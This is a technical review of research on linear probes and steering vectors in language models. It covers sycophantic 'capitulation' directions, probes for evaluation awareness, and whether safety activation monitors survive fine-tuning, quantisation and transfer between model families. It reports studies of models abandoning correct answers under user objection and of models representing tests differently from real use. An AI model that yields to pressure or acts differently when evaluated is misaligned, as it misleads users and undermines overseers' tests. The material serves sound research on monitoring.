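The title's claim that architecture "determines" the result is too strong. Mistral 7B has the same number of layers, heads and entries per activation as Llama-3.1-8B, yet its correlation was 0.313, more than three times as high. Training must also matter, or some detail of the architecture that this comparison leaves out. In Pythia, the only models with 24 layers were also the only ones with 16 heads, so the data can't separate the effect of layer count from that of head count. Two of the eight models picked in advance would have a 1 in 28 chance of having the two lowest scores,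 but the pattern is weaker evidence if the models were grouped after the scores were known.

The scores also rose and fell during training. The 1.4B model had a correlation of 0.314 early on, 0.113 after 32,000 steps, 0.214 after 64,000 and 0.106 at the end. Its score at 64,000 steps was slightly higher than that of the finished 2.8B model, which Carmichael counts as healthy. The 1.4B model's next-token predictions kept improving throughout these changes, so better prediction doesn't guarantee more readable errors.

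Measuring confidence by the highest probability alone leaves out how the model spreads the remaining probability over other tokens. When Carmichael also controlled for that spread, the correlation in Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.240 to 0.103, about the level of the low-scoring models before this extra control. So part of what separates healthy models from the others can be found in their output.

The practical gain is also small. With 10% of GPT-2's tokens flagged, the errors that Carmichael's probe caught and a confidence monitor missed made up 10.8% of all errors. Random flagging would have caught about 8.1%. With 20% of tokens flagged, the figures were 14.9% and 13.0%. An "error" here is any token with above-median loss, which is very different from a response that readers would judge bad. On confident falsehoods in TruthfulQA, the probe had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.57 in three models.

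### Giving in to a user who objects

In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found a direction that seemed to become usable only in models above a certain size. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models trivia questions and then objected to the answers. They counted it as a flip when a model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and as a hold when it kept the correct answer.

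They took the activation at the last token before the model's second reply. For each question where the model flipped under some kinds of objection and held under others, they subtracted the average activation for holds from the average for flips. The direction is the average of these differences over questions. Comparing within questions stops the direction from simply detecting hard questions. They scored each question with a direction fitted to all the others.

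Before collecting data, they decided to count a direction as usable only if its AUROC was at least 0.70 and at least two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

| Size | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.678 | – |
| 1B | – | 0.569 |
| 1.5B | 0.632 | – |
| 3B | 0.617 | 0.655 |
| 7B (Qwen) or 8B (Llama) | 0.778 | 0.710 |
| 14B | 0.720 | – |

Only the three models with at least 7 billion parameters met both conditions. Every smaller model except the 0.5B one scored higher with real labels than with shuffled ones, so these models carried a weak signal. The AUROC jumped between 3B and 7B in Qwen but rose gradually in Llama.

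The evidence for a threshold is weak. Each direction came from between 17 and 84 questions, and Aamir and Bin Adil report no confidence intervals for the AUROCs. They also used the best layer in each model, which somewhat inflates every score. The 14B model rarely flipped, so its score may be lower only because it supplied fewer examples. The Llama models aren't independent, because Meta made the 1B and 3B versions by cutting down the 8B one and training them to imitate larger models. This lack of independence also complicates Carmichael's comparison of the same three models.

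### A significant direction with no clear effect

Aamir and Bin Adil then removed the direction at every layer of three of the models and asked them new questions. They compared flip rates on the questions that a model initially answered correctly both with and without the direction.

| Model | AUROC | Change in flip rate, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
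| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

Removing the direction in Qwen-7B reduced flips by about a quarter, from 17.8% to 13.0%. In Qwen-1.5B, the direction was statistically significant (its AUROC of 0.632 was above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.580), but removing it had no detectable effect. Aamir and Bin Adil note that a significant direction may carry little information about flips, and that the model may not use it. They suggest that how far a direction exceeds the 0.70 threshold predicts whether removing it will have an effect.

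Three models are too few to establish that rule. The interval for Qwen-1.5B includes a reduction of 4.8 points, so removing its direction might have had the same effect as in Qwen-7B. Llama-8B is a clearer contrast because its interval excludes a reduction of that size. But Llama differs from Qwen in much more than its probe's AUROC, and other directions may cause it to give in. Removing random directions from Qwen-7B would also test for general damage more directly than removing a weak direction from a different model.

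### Five measurement hazards

Aamir and Bin Adil describe five choices that changed their results. Most of these choices affected some models far more than others, so a researcher could easily mistake their effects for differences between model families or sizes.

- Numerical precision: running a model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed 10% to 12% of the labels, although the prompts and weights were the same.
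- What counts as giving in: a model can switch to a wrong answer or withdraw its answer without giving another. Counting only switches, Qwen-1.5B gave in more to simple doubt than to emotional appeals. Counting both, it appeared to do the opposite, though that result was not significant. Qwen-7B showed the same pattern either way.
- Wording of the objection: some versions left out the request to reconsider, and models then responded to the framing. Told that their friends disagreed, for example, they replied that they had no friends. Such replies made up between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals, depending on the model.
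- Software: the program that removes directions made Llama-8B repeat itself endlessly in 13% of replies, compared with under 1% in the program used for ordinary replies. Qwen-7B showed no such problem.
- Significance thresholds: adding two standard deviations to the shuffled average works poorly when shuffled scores include many extreme values. In Qwen-7B, this rule rejected an attention head with an AUROC of 0.840, although the head passed a stricter-sounding test based on the highest shuffled scores among all 784 heads.

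Wording had also produced a misleading result in an earlier study, which used a single sentence for each kind of objection. In Llama-1B, questions where only the emotional objection caused a flip outnumbered those where only simple doubt did by four to one. With five wordings of each objection, the ratio was 0.86, close to even, so the original result reflected the two particular sentences used.

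### Changing the prompts reverses the trend

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that wording can do the same to a probe's score. It studies evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model's activations differ between a test and ordinary use. The usual method takes the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use, then checks how well this direction separates other examples of the two.

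Studies that used this method have reported opposite relationships between model size and scores. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) reported that scores rise with size across four model families, and that size matters more than family. Manek (2026) reported that scores fall as size increases.

Noël wrote six introductions that announce a test, such as a benchmark or a supervised trial, and six that describe ordinary use, such as a private chat or a request from an app. He paired each test introduction with each ordinary-use one, which gave 36 pairs and one direction per pair. He put the same task text after every introduction so that only the introductions could make the directions differ. He then scored all 36 directions in each model on the same 400 examples.

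The table shows scores for four Qwen2.5 models, with the introduction about a supervised trial paired with three descriptions of ordinary use. Each score is the largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer.

| Ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
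| A private chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher would conclude from the first row alone that larger models are more aware of being tested, and from the last row alone that they are less aware. The correlation was positive for 21 of the 36 pairs and negative for the other 15, and both published results lie within the range of these correlations.

Correlations over four models can easily be extreme by chance, but these were fairly repeatable. When Noël split the 400 examples in half and calculated each pair's slope on each half, the two sets of slopes correlated at 0.78. Positive and negative correlations also both appeared across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2, although 83% of the pairs in OLMo-2 had positive correlations.

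The directions also varied with the pair of introductions used to build them. Two directions built from the same pair but different task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

### Where the variation comes from

Noël divided the total variance in scores into components to find out how much of it comes from the model. Suppose model A scores 0.24 with one pair of prompts and 0.16 with another, while model B scores 0.16 and 0.24. Both models and both pairs of prompts average 0.20, so all of the variation comes from the particular combination of model and prompts, which statisticians call an interaction.

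More test items would make those four scores more precise, but A would still score higher with one pair of prompts and B with the other. Testing more prompt pairs would show whether either model scores higher in general.

In the four Qwen2.5 models, stable differences between models made up 0.8% of the variance. Noël measures how reliably a study can rank the models with

reliability = *M* / (*M* + *P*/*p* + *I*/*n* + *R*/(*pn*)).

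*M* is the variance between models, *P* is the variance from models responding differently to different prompts, *I* is the equivalent for test items, and *R* is the remaining variance. The study uses *p* pairs of prompts and *n* blocks of items. A reliability of 1 means the ranking contains no error, and 0.8 is a conventional target.

If *M* is 1, Noël's results imply that *P* is about 46 and *I* about 3.4. With one pair of prompts, reliability can't exceed 1 / (1 + 46), or about 0.02, even with unlimited items, because *P* is undivided. With unlimited prompts and his four blocks of items, it reaches 1 / (1 + 3.4/4), or about 0.54. More items help only after a study has enough prompts to make *P*/*p* small.

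Noël estimates that about nine pairs of prompts would give a reliability of 0.8 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest. In OLMo-2, where he measured larger differences between models, the estimate was ten. These figures treat the pairs as independent, but his 36 pairs reuse the same twelve introductions. Accounting for this overlap lowers the full design's reliability from 0.63 to 0.26.

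The 0.8% is imprecise because it comes from only four models. The share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, but in all three families the interaction between model and prompt was larger than the stable differences between models.

Other unreported choices also affected the results. Noël wrote twelve versions of the analysis that all fitted the published descriptions but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. In a separate breakdown of the variance, the choice of version accounted for 27.5%, more than any other single component.

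The test examples may also be a poor measure of awareness. The "test" examples were mostly multiple-choice questions and the non-test examples were real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions built with randomly flipped labels scored 70% to 116% as high as Manek's published directions. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published direction scored 0.190, and directions with flipped labels averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on the prompt format.

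### Does the problem extend to quality probes?

Noël did not test probes for preference, correctness or tone, so applying the results to them is an inference from the shared method. The inference is strongest for persona vectors and other tone directions, which researchers also build by subtracting activations under contrasting instructions. If one researcher contrasts "be kind" with "be blunt" and another "comfort the user" with "be efficient", they could rank the same models differently. Noël's score may exaggerate the problem, though, because |AUROC − 0.5| can be high even when a direction points the wrong way, and anyone using a warmth direction to choose responses has to determine its sign first.

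The inference is weaker for probes trained on labelled responses. Labels from the same kind of data as the test constrain the direction much more than a pair of introductions does, which may be why Wu and Wei found such regular trends. But the wording of a judging prompt can still affect these probes. In Chi and colleagues' essay study, for instance, leaving out the essay question and the instruction changed kappa considerably. Nobody seems to have tested many judging prompts across many models to see whether the ranking of quality probes stays the same.

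### What a fair comparison must report

To compare quality probes across models, a researcher should give every reader model the same responses and verdicts. If each model writes its own responses, the test changes with the model. For example, in Aamir and Bin Adil's study, only 17 questions produced both outcomes in the smallest Qwen model, compared with 75 in the 7B model.

A researcher should report the score for each prompt separately and vary both sides of any contrast. An average over prompts is useful for ranking models, but by itself it doesn't show whether the ranking changes from one prompt to the next.

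Each model also needs its own baselines. One should use directions fitted to shuffled labels, with the layer chosen the same way, because a model with more layers offers more chances for a high score by luck. Another should use only the text. If the probe predicts errors, it should also be compared with the model's output confidence.

Studies should report the number of training labels with every score, and preferably give scores for several numbers of labels. Carmichael's correlation for Qwen2.5-0.5B was about 0.15 with up to 450 training tokens per activation dimension, 0.215 with 600 and 0.248 with 1,000. He used 600 for this model and 350 for the others. With 350, this model's correlation would have been close to his cut-off for a model that has lost the signal.

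Raw projections aren't comparable between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's study, Llama's and Gemma's activations differ so much in scale that a projection of 5 could be large in one and negligible in the other. Pairwise accuracy and AUROC avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. Researchers should also report the layer rule, how they combined tokens, the numerical precision, the software, the exact model versions and which models share a parent.

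Finally, the difference between two models needs its own margin of error. Suppose probes in two models are right on 61% and 63% of the same 1,000 response pairs, and they disagree on 200 of them. The second probe is then right on 110 of the 200 and the first on 90. The standard error of the two-point difference is √200 / 1,000, or 1.4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Even a clear difference would apply only to the prompt the researcher used. To claim that quality is easier to read from one model, she would have to show that its probe remains more accurate when she rewords the prompt.

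## Does a direction survive fine-tuning and distillation?

A developer who fine-tunes a model would save work by reusing her existing probe or steering vector, since a new one needs fresh labels and tests. She can apply the old one unchanged because fine-tuning normally keeps the parent model's dimensions and starts from its weights, so each entry of an activation begins with the meaning it had in the parent. Training then changes the weights gradually, and swapping the meanings of two entries would not reduce the training error.

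How far the activations move depends on the training. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compares the activations of base models and models trained from them on the same prompts. In the versions tested, the activations after reinforcement learning alone had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. After distillation, which here means fine-tuning on 800,000 examples prepared with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, the average was between 0.79 and 0.96.

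### How a probe can keep its ranking after a rotation

Suppose each activation has two entries, and a probe uses the first entry as a prompt's score and flags the prompt if that score is above 1. In the parent model, activations average (0, 0) on safe prompts and (2, 0) on unsafe prompts, so the mean difference is (2, 0).

Now suppose fine-tuning adds 1.15 to the second entry for every unsafe prompt. The mean difference rotates by about 30°, to (2, 1.15). But the probe doesn't use the second entry, so every prompt keeps its score and the ranking doesn't change. A new probe that also used the second entry might do better.

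A rotation of the same size makes the old probe somewhat worse if the unsafe average moves to (1.73, 1) instead. The gap between the averages along the first entry shrinks from 2 to 1.73, which is 87% (cos 30°) of the full distance between them. If the activations are normally distributed with equal spread in every direction, the old probe would have an AUROC of 0.87 when a new one would have 0.90.

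Training can also shift or rescale the activations. Adding 0.5 to the first entry for every prompt doesn't change the ranking, but a safe prompt that used to score 0.7 now scores 1.2 and gets flagged. Halving the first entry also preserves the ranking, but the average unsafe prompt then only just reaches the threshold. The gap between the classes halves too, so a steering vector of fixed length along that entry becomes twice as large relative to the gap.

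### Reusing a probe after distillation

Tsatsos trained probes on four base models to separate unsafe prompts from safe ones. He then applied each probe, with its original offset and scaling, to two models derived from the same base: DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model and the original developer's chat model. The 450 prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark that uses alarming words in both safe and unsafe prompts. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with one about killing a person. Each probe was a logistic regression on the average activation over a prompt's last eight tokens, and Tsatsos tested it on prompt types left out of training.

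The table gives AUROCs. "Own probe" means a probe trained on the successor with the same prompts, which serves as a ceiling for the reused probe. The last column gives the angle between the two models' mean differences.

| Base model and successor | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
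| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |

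The reused probes lost at most 0.011 and sometimes gained, probably because the two classes were easier to separate in the successors. Probes trained on the successors themselves did better by 0.006 to 0.033, so retraining would have helped a little. The loss from reuse could also be somewhat larger than measured. For the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval includes a drop of 0.045, and Tsatsos notes that the intervals are too narrow because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts.

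He also tested the probes on OR-Bench, a different collection of harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 when he moved the probes to the successors. A successor's own probe did not always score higher than the reused one. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the reused probe scored about 0.763 and the model's own probe 0.735. In the chat version of Qwen2.5-14B, the model's own probe scored 0.06 higher than the reused one.

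The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC well. If the losses came only from rotation, and the activations were spread equally in every direction, the reused probes would have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. This fits the example in which part of the rotation is along an entry that the probe ignores. The evidence is weak, however, because the margins of error for single models were 11 to 19 percentage points and the chat models did not consistently keep more separation than predicted. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", turned by similar amounts during distillation, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

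The labels in this experiment describe prompts, and no model wrote a response. The result makes it plausible that a probe for response quality would survive distillation, but Tsatsos did not test one.

### Some probes survive better than others

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies truthfulness, which is closer to quality. For Llama-3.1-8B and two fine-tuned versions, it computes a truthfulness direction as the difference between the model's mean activations on true and false statements, such as claims about which country a city is in. On six sets of statements, the base model's direction classified the chat version's activations about as accurately as the chat version's own direction did, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. But fine-tuning changed the direction for refusing harmful requests, and the base model's refusal direction generally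 worked poorly in the fine-tuned models.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found many more failures. He trained probes for four tasks on chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models and retested the same probes. Some updates only quantised the model, storing its weights at lower precision. Others used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

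| Update | Median change in AUROC | Cases with a drop of at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, three kinds | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1–3% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

These percentages are less precise than they would be with 2,520 independent cases, because Duan's cases come from only two models and four tasks. Duan counted every layer and every random training sample as a separate case.

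The task probably explains part of why Tsatsos saw smaller losses. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for probes that detected personal information, but in only 8% for probes trained on XSTest, the benchmark Tsatsos used, so his probes may have detected an unusually robust property. Duan also tested layers at fixed intervals, including early ones, while Tsatsos chose layers where the classes separated well. The amount of training doesn't explain the smaller losses, since distillation on 800,000 examples is a heavier intervention than a small LoRA addition.

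When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, the new probes typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. The models still contained the information, but the old direction no longer matched it. A smaller check of 12 cases is more worrying for anyone scoring responses, because AUROC fell more for probes that read responses (0.082) than for probes that read prompts (0.030).

### Swapping steering vectors

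Steering vectors can also work in models derived from the original. Du and colleagues added their truthfulness directions to make models call false statements true, or true ones false. They measured the effect as a share of the largest possible change in the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE". If the gap for false statements starts at −0.6, it can rise by at most 1.6, so steering that raises it to 0.68 has an effect of 1.28 / 1.6, or 0.8. In the chat version of Llama, the base model's direction had an effect of 0.66 to 0.90, within 0.04 of the effect of the chat version's own direction on every set of statements.

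Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, tested vectors that improve mathematical answers. They used reinforcement learning to train one vector for each layer, leaving the model's weights alone, and then swapped the vectors between related models. They express the result as a normalised gain,

(score with donor's vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none),

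where each score is the average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. A gain of 1 means that the donor's vectors work as well as the recipient's own, and a negative gain means that they do harm.

| Donor → recipient | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base → Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Instruct → base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Base → Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Math → base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
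| Instruct → Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math → Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Most swapped vectors helped, but many gave less than half the benefit of the recipient model's own vectors. Base vectors helped the Instruct (chat) models more than Instruct vectors helped the base models. Swaps between the Instruct and Math versions helped least on average. Those two versions were trained separately from the same base model, so their activations could have diverged during both rounds of training.

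The −0.34 reflects a loss of only one percentage point. Qwen2.5-7B Instruct scored 35.8% without vectors, 34.8% with the Math vectors, and 38.9% with its own vectors. The loss is about a third of the gain from the model's own vectors because that gain was also small, at 3.1 points.

The result of the swap between the two Llama models depended on the prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each question. Llama Instruct's gain of 0.74 was measured with the base model's template, where the base vectors raised its score from 3.3% to 17.0%. With a different template, the base vectors gave no benefit, since Instruct scored 11.8% without them and 11.7% with them. Much of the original gain may have come from compensating for a template that didn't suit the chat model, although the experiment doesn't show this directly.

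Vectors from a fine-tuned model can also help steer the base model it came from. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built vectors for instructions such as "format the output as JSON" by taking the mean difference in activations between the same requests with and without the instruction. Vectors from the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B made the base models follow formatting instructions more often. In the 2B model, they worked better than the base model's own vectors. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models may represent instructions more effectively. The test measured whether outputs had the requested format, which is only a small part of whether readers would prefer them.

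### What to recheck after an update

Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantisation. For a quality probe, the first check is whether it still ranks better responses above worse ones. A developer can test this by running the same labelled response pairs through the old and new models, so that only the activations differ. If the updated model will also write the responses, she needs new pairs from it too, because fine-tuning may have changed its style. She should also train a new probe on the updated model. If it does much better than the old probe, the old direction is out of date. Measuring the angle between the two models' mean differences does not replace these tests.

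A small average drop can hide a much larger one on a particular topic. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer for Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC fell by an average of only 0.019 in the distilled model, but by 0.125 on prompts about historical events. The ranking can also degrade more among the highest scores than it does overall. Duan's probes for harmful requests lost a median of 0.024 AUROC, but the share of harmful requests they caught at a 1% false-alarm rate typically fell by 10 percentage points. Best-of-*n* selection also depends on the highest scores, so it needs to be tested directly.

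A probe that still ranks prompts well after distillation may need a new threshold. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts in the base models, and 38% to 68% in the distilled ones. The AUROC for separating these prompts from harmful ones changed by at most 0.042, so the scores had probably shifted upwards for both kinds of prompt. Picking the best of several responses to the same request doesn't require a threshold, but a developer who filters responses would have to reset it with labelled examples from the updated model.

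The best layer may also change. In Duan's study, LoRA lowered AUROC at most depths, and QLoRA lowered it most in the middle layers, where probes often work best. The developer should therefore compare several layers in the updated model and keep separate examples for the final test. If she steers the model, she should also retest the steering strength with the prompt template she will use in practice.

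## Can a direction be carried into a different model?

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so a direction found in the parent usually keeps some of its meaning in the fine-tuned model. Llama and Mistral have no common parent, so someone who switches from one to the other has to fit a new direction or convert the old one.

A direction found in one model doesn't work unchanged in another, even if both models' activations have the same number of entries. Training starts from random weights, so a property that mostly affects entry 7 in one model may mostly affect entry 1,200 in another, or slightly affect hundreds of entries. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tested this with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers and 4,096 entries per activation. They trained probes on one model's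 activations for multiple-choice trivia questions and applied them unchanged to the other model's. The average AUROC was 0.480, no better than guessing.

### Fitting a map on neutral text

Sadeghi and Becker convert directions between their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They run the same neutral texts through two models, A and B, and record one activation from each model for every text. They then look for a matrix *M* and an offset *b* that predict B's activation from A's:

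*h*_B ≈ *Mh*_A + *b*.

The texts are 6,400 sentences from Wikipedia, each used once in full and once cut to its first half. They have no labels for truthfulness or sentiment.

The map *M* from Llama to Gemma has 3,840 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 15.7 million numbers. Sadeghi and Becker have only about three texts per number in each row, so they use ridge regression and choose the strength of its penalty on 3,200 other texts.

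They also fit a separate map in the opposite direction,

*h*_A ≈ *Rh*_B + *b*′.

The reverse map *R* isn't the inverse of *M*, because a matrix with different numbers of rows and columns has no inverse.

### Two rules for moving a direction

A steering vector *v* changes an activation from *h*_A to *h*_A + *v*. The forward map sends these two activations to *Mh*_A + *b* and *Mh*_A + *Mv* + *b*, which differ by *Mv*, so the steering vector for model B is *Mv*.

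A probe *w* has to give a score to activations from B. One way is to convert each activation back into A's coordinates with the reverse map and apply the original probe there:

*w*·(*Rh*_B + *b*′) = (*R*ᵀ*w*)·*h*_B + *w*·*b*′.

The carried probe is therefore *R*ᵀ*w*, where *R*ᵀ is the transpose of *R* (*R* with its rows and columns swapped). The last term is the same for every text, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

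For example, suppose activations have two entries, and model B's are the same as model A's except that the first entry is ten times as large. The forward map multiplies the first entry by 10, and the reverse map divides it by 10. If the original probe is (1, 1), the probe rule gives (0.1, 1) and the steering rule gives (10, 1).

| | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation in A | (2, 3) | (1, 5) |
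| Activation in B | (20, 3) | (10, 5) |
| Score in A with (1, 1) | 5 | 6 |
| Score in B with (0.1, 1) | 5 | 6 |
| Score in B with (10, 1) | 203 | 105 |

When scoring texts in B, the probe rule reproduces both scores, while the steering rule reverses the ranking. Steering B requires the steering rule instead. Adding (1, 1) to the first text's activation in A gives (3, 4), which corresponds to (30, 4) in B. The text's activation in B is (20, 3), so reaching (30, 4) requires adding (10, 1). Adding the probe rule's vector, (0.1, 1), would move the first entry by only 1% of the required amount.

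Choosing the right rule also matters in practice. When Sadeghi and Becker moved probes into Gemma with the probe rule, the probes reached 86% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of Gemma's own probes. With the steering rule, they reached at most 17%, and one did worse than chance. Gemma's steering vectors had almost no effect in Llama and Qwen when moved with the probe rule, but with the steering rule they had 62% to 81% of the effect of those models' own vectors.

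The two rules agree if one model's activations are a rotated copy of the other's, because a rotation's transpose is its inverse. Sadeghi and Becker constrained the map between models to be as close to a rotation as their different dimensions allow. Probes then transferred about as well as before in 10 of 12 cases, but sentiment probes transferred less well into Gemma.

### Why a linear map might exist

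It isn't obvious that a matrix could translate between two models that different companies trained separately. The usual argument for it assumes that both models encode the same concepts. Let *z* be a list with one number for the strength of each concept in a text, and suppose each model builds its activation by adding up fixed directions, one per concept, in proportion to these strengths:

*h*_A = *D*_A*z* and *h*_B = *D*_B*z*.

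The columns of *D*_A and *D*_B are the concept directions. If no column of *D*_A is a combination of the others, there is a matrix *D*_A⁺ that recovers the strengths from the activation, so that *z* = *D*_A⁺*h*_A. Substituting this into the second equation gives

*h*_B = *D*_B*D*_A⁺*h*_A,

which is a linear map from A to B. It turns A's direction for each concept into B's direction for the same concept, and nobody has to say which concept is which.

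Bello and colleagues (2025) call their version of this idea the linear representation transferability hypothesis. Huh and colleagues (2024) make a broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models organise examples in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable.

The argument can fail if one model lacks the concept, as when a small model can't tell which of two answers is correct. It can also fail if a model encodes more concepts than its activations have entries. Some directions must then be combinations of others, so the strengths can't all be recovered exactly.

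Even if a perfect map exists, the neutral texts may not be enough to find it. Sentences from an encyclopedia, for example, vary a lot in topic but not much in warmth. If the texts don't vary in warmth at all, they provide no evidence about where A's warmth direction should go in B, and the ridge penalty shrinks the mapped direction towards zero.

Sadeghi and Becker's maps show signs of this problem. They explained 48% to 70% of the variation in the target model's activations on new neutral texts, but only 23% to 47% on the texts used for sentiment and 13% to 26% on those used for truthfulness.

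### Truthfulness and sentiment across three families

Carried directions worked fairly well despite these imperfect maps. The table compares each one with the target model's own direction. For probes, it shows how far the carried probe's AUROC is above chance (0.5), as a percentage of the same figure for the target's own probe. For example, if the target's own probe scores 0.96 and the carried one 0.88, the result is 0.38 / 0.46, or 83%. For steering, it shows the effect of the carried mean difference as a percentage of the effect of the target's own, when both have the same side effect on neutral text.

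| Source → target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

The probes kept 81% to 91%, and steering kept 44% to 93%. The probe kept the larger share in all 12 cases except sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

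Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to call a share of at least 80% strong and one below 50% weak. By these thresholds, two cases are strong for both probing and steering, and one, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, is strong for probing but weak for steering. The other nine are inconclusive because their steering shares fall between the thresholds. Sadeghi and Becker therefore call the probes' advantage a tendency.

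Part of this tendency comes from AUROC's upper limit of 1. The target models' own probes scored 0.96 to 0.98, and in that range a large loss of separation lowers AUROC relatively little. For example, an AUROC of 0.97 corresponds to a separation (*d*′) of 2.66 standard deviations. If a carried probe loses a third of that separation, its *d*′ falls to 1.77 and its AUROC to about 0.895, so it keeps 84% of the above-chance AUROC.

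Measured by *d*′, the carried probes kept 65% to 79% of their performance. They still kept a larger share than steering in all six truthfulness cases, but in only three of the six sentiment cases. The two shares measure different things, so a difference of a few points between them means little.

A third concept, "unknown", supports the tendency more clearly. Sadeghi and Becker's direction for it made models say "I don't know" more often, and came from questions on which the models' own probes scored only 0.92 to 0.94. Across six cases, carried probes kept 82% to 92% of the *d*′ of the target model's own probes, while carried steering vectors had 30% to 79% of the effect of the target's own vectors.

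These cases all come from the same three models, so they are not independent. A peculiarity of Gemma, for instance, would affect four of the six rows in the table. The maps may also cause some of the steering loss. A map that fits the relevant texts poorly could weaken a steering vector even if the two models encode the concept in matching ways.

A direction carried from another model can steer the target model without resembling the target's own direction. Sadeghi and Becker carried the sentiment mean differences from Llama and Qwen into Gemma. Llama's vector had a cosine similarity of −0.17 with Gemma's own mean difference, and Qwen's had −0.02, yet both had at least 70% of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference lies along directions that have little to do with sentiment, so cosine similarity is weak evidence of whether a carried vector would steer like Gemma's own, and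 a researcher has to test the carried vector in the target model.

### Describing a text by its similarity to other texts

Bakker and Louizos avoid fitting a map altogether. They choose a fixed set of texts, called anchors, and describe every other text by the angles between its activation and the activations of the anchors:

angle(*u*, *v*) = arccos(*u*·*v* / (|*u*||*v*|)).

The resulting list of angles is called a relative representation. With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles in any model, and the twelfth entry is always the angle to the twelfth anchor. A probe trained on one model's lists can therefore run directly on another's.

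Suppose a text has the activation (1.73, 1), and two anchors have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The text's activation is at 30° to the first anchor's and 60° to the second's. If a second model's activations are the same but rotated by a quarter turn, the text has (−1, 1.73) and the anchors have (0, 1) and (−1, 0). All the entries have changed, but the angles are the same.

Some linear maps do change angles, though. If the second model instead makes the first entry ten times as large, the angles become about 3° and 87°. A relative representation can't correct for this stretching the way a fitted map could, so the method relies on a closer match between the models than Sadeghi and Becker's does.

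Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one list before measuring angles, so they don't have to choose a matching layer in each model. The list has 131,072 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. They then train a logistic regression on the source model's angles. To use it on a new model, they run the anchors through that model once, without labels.

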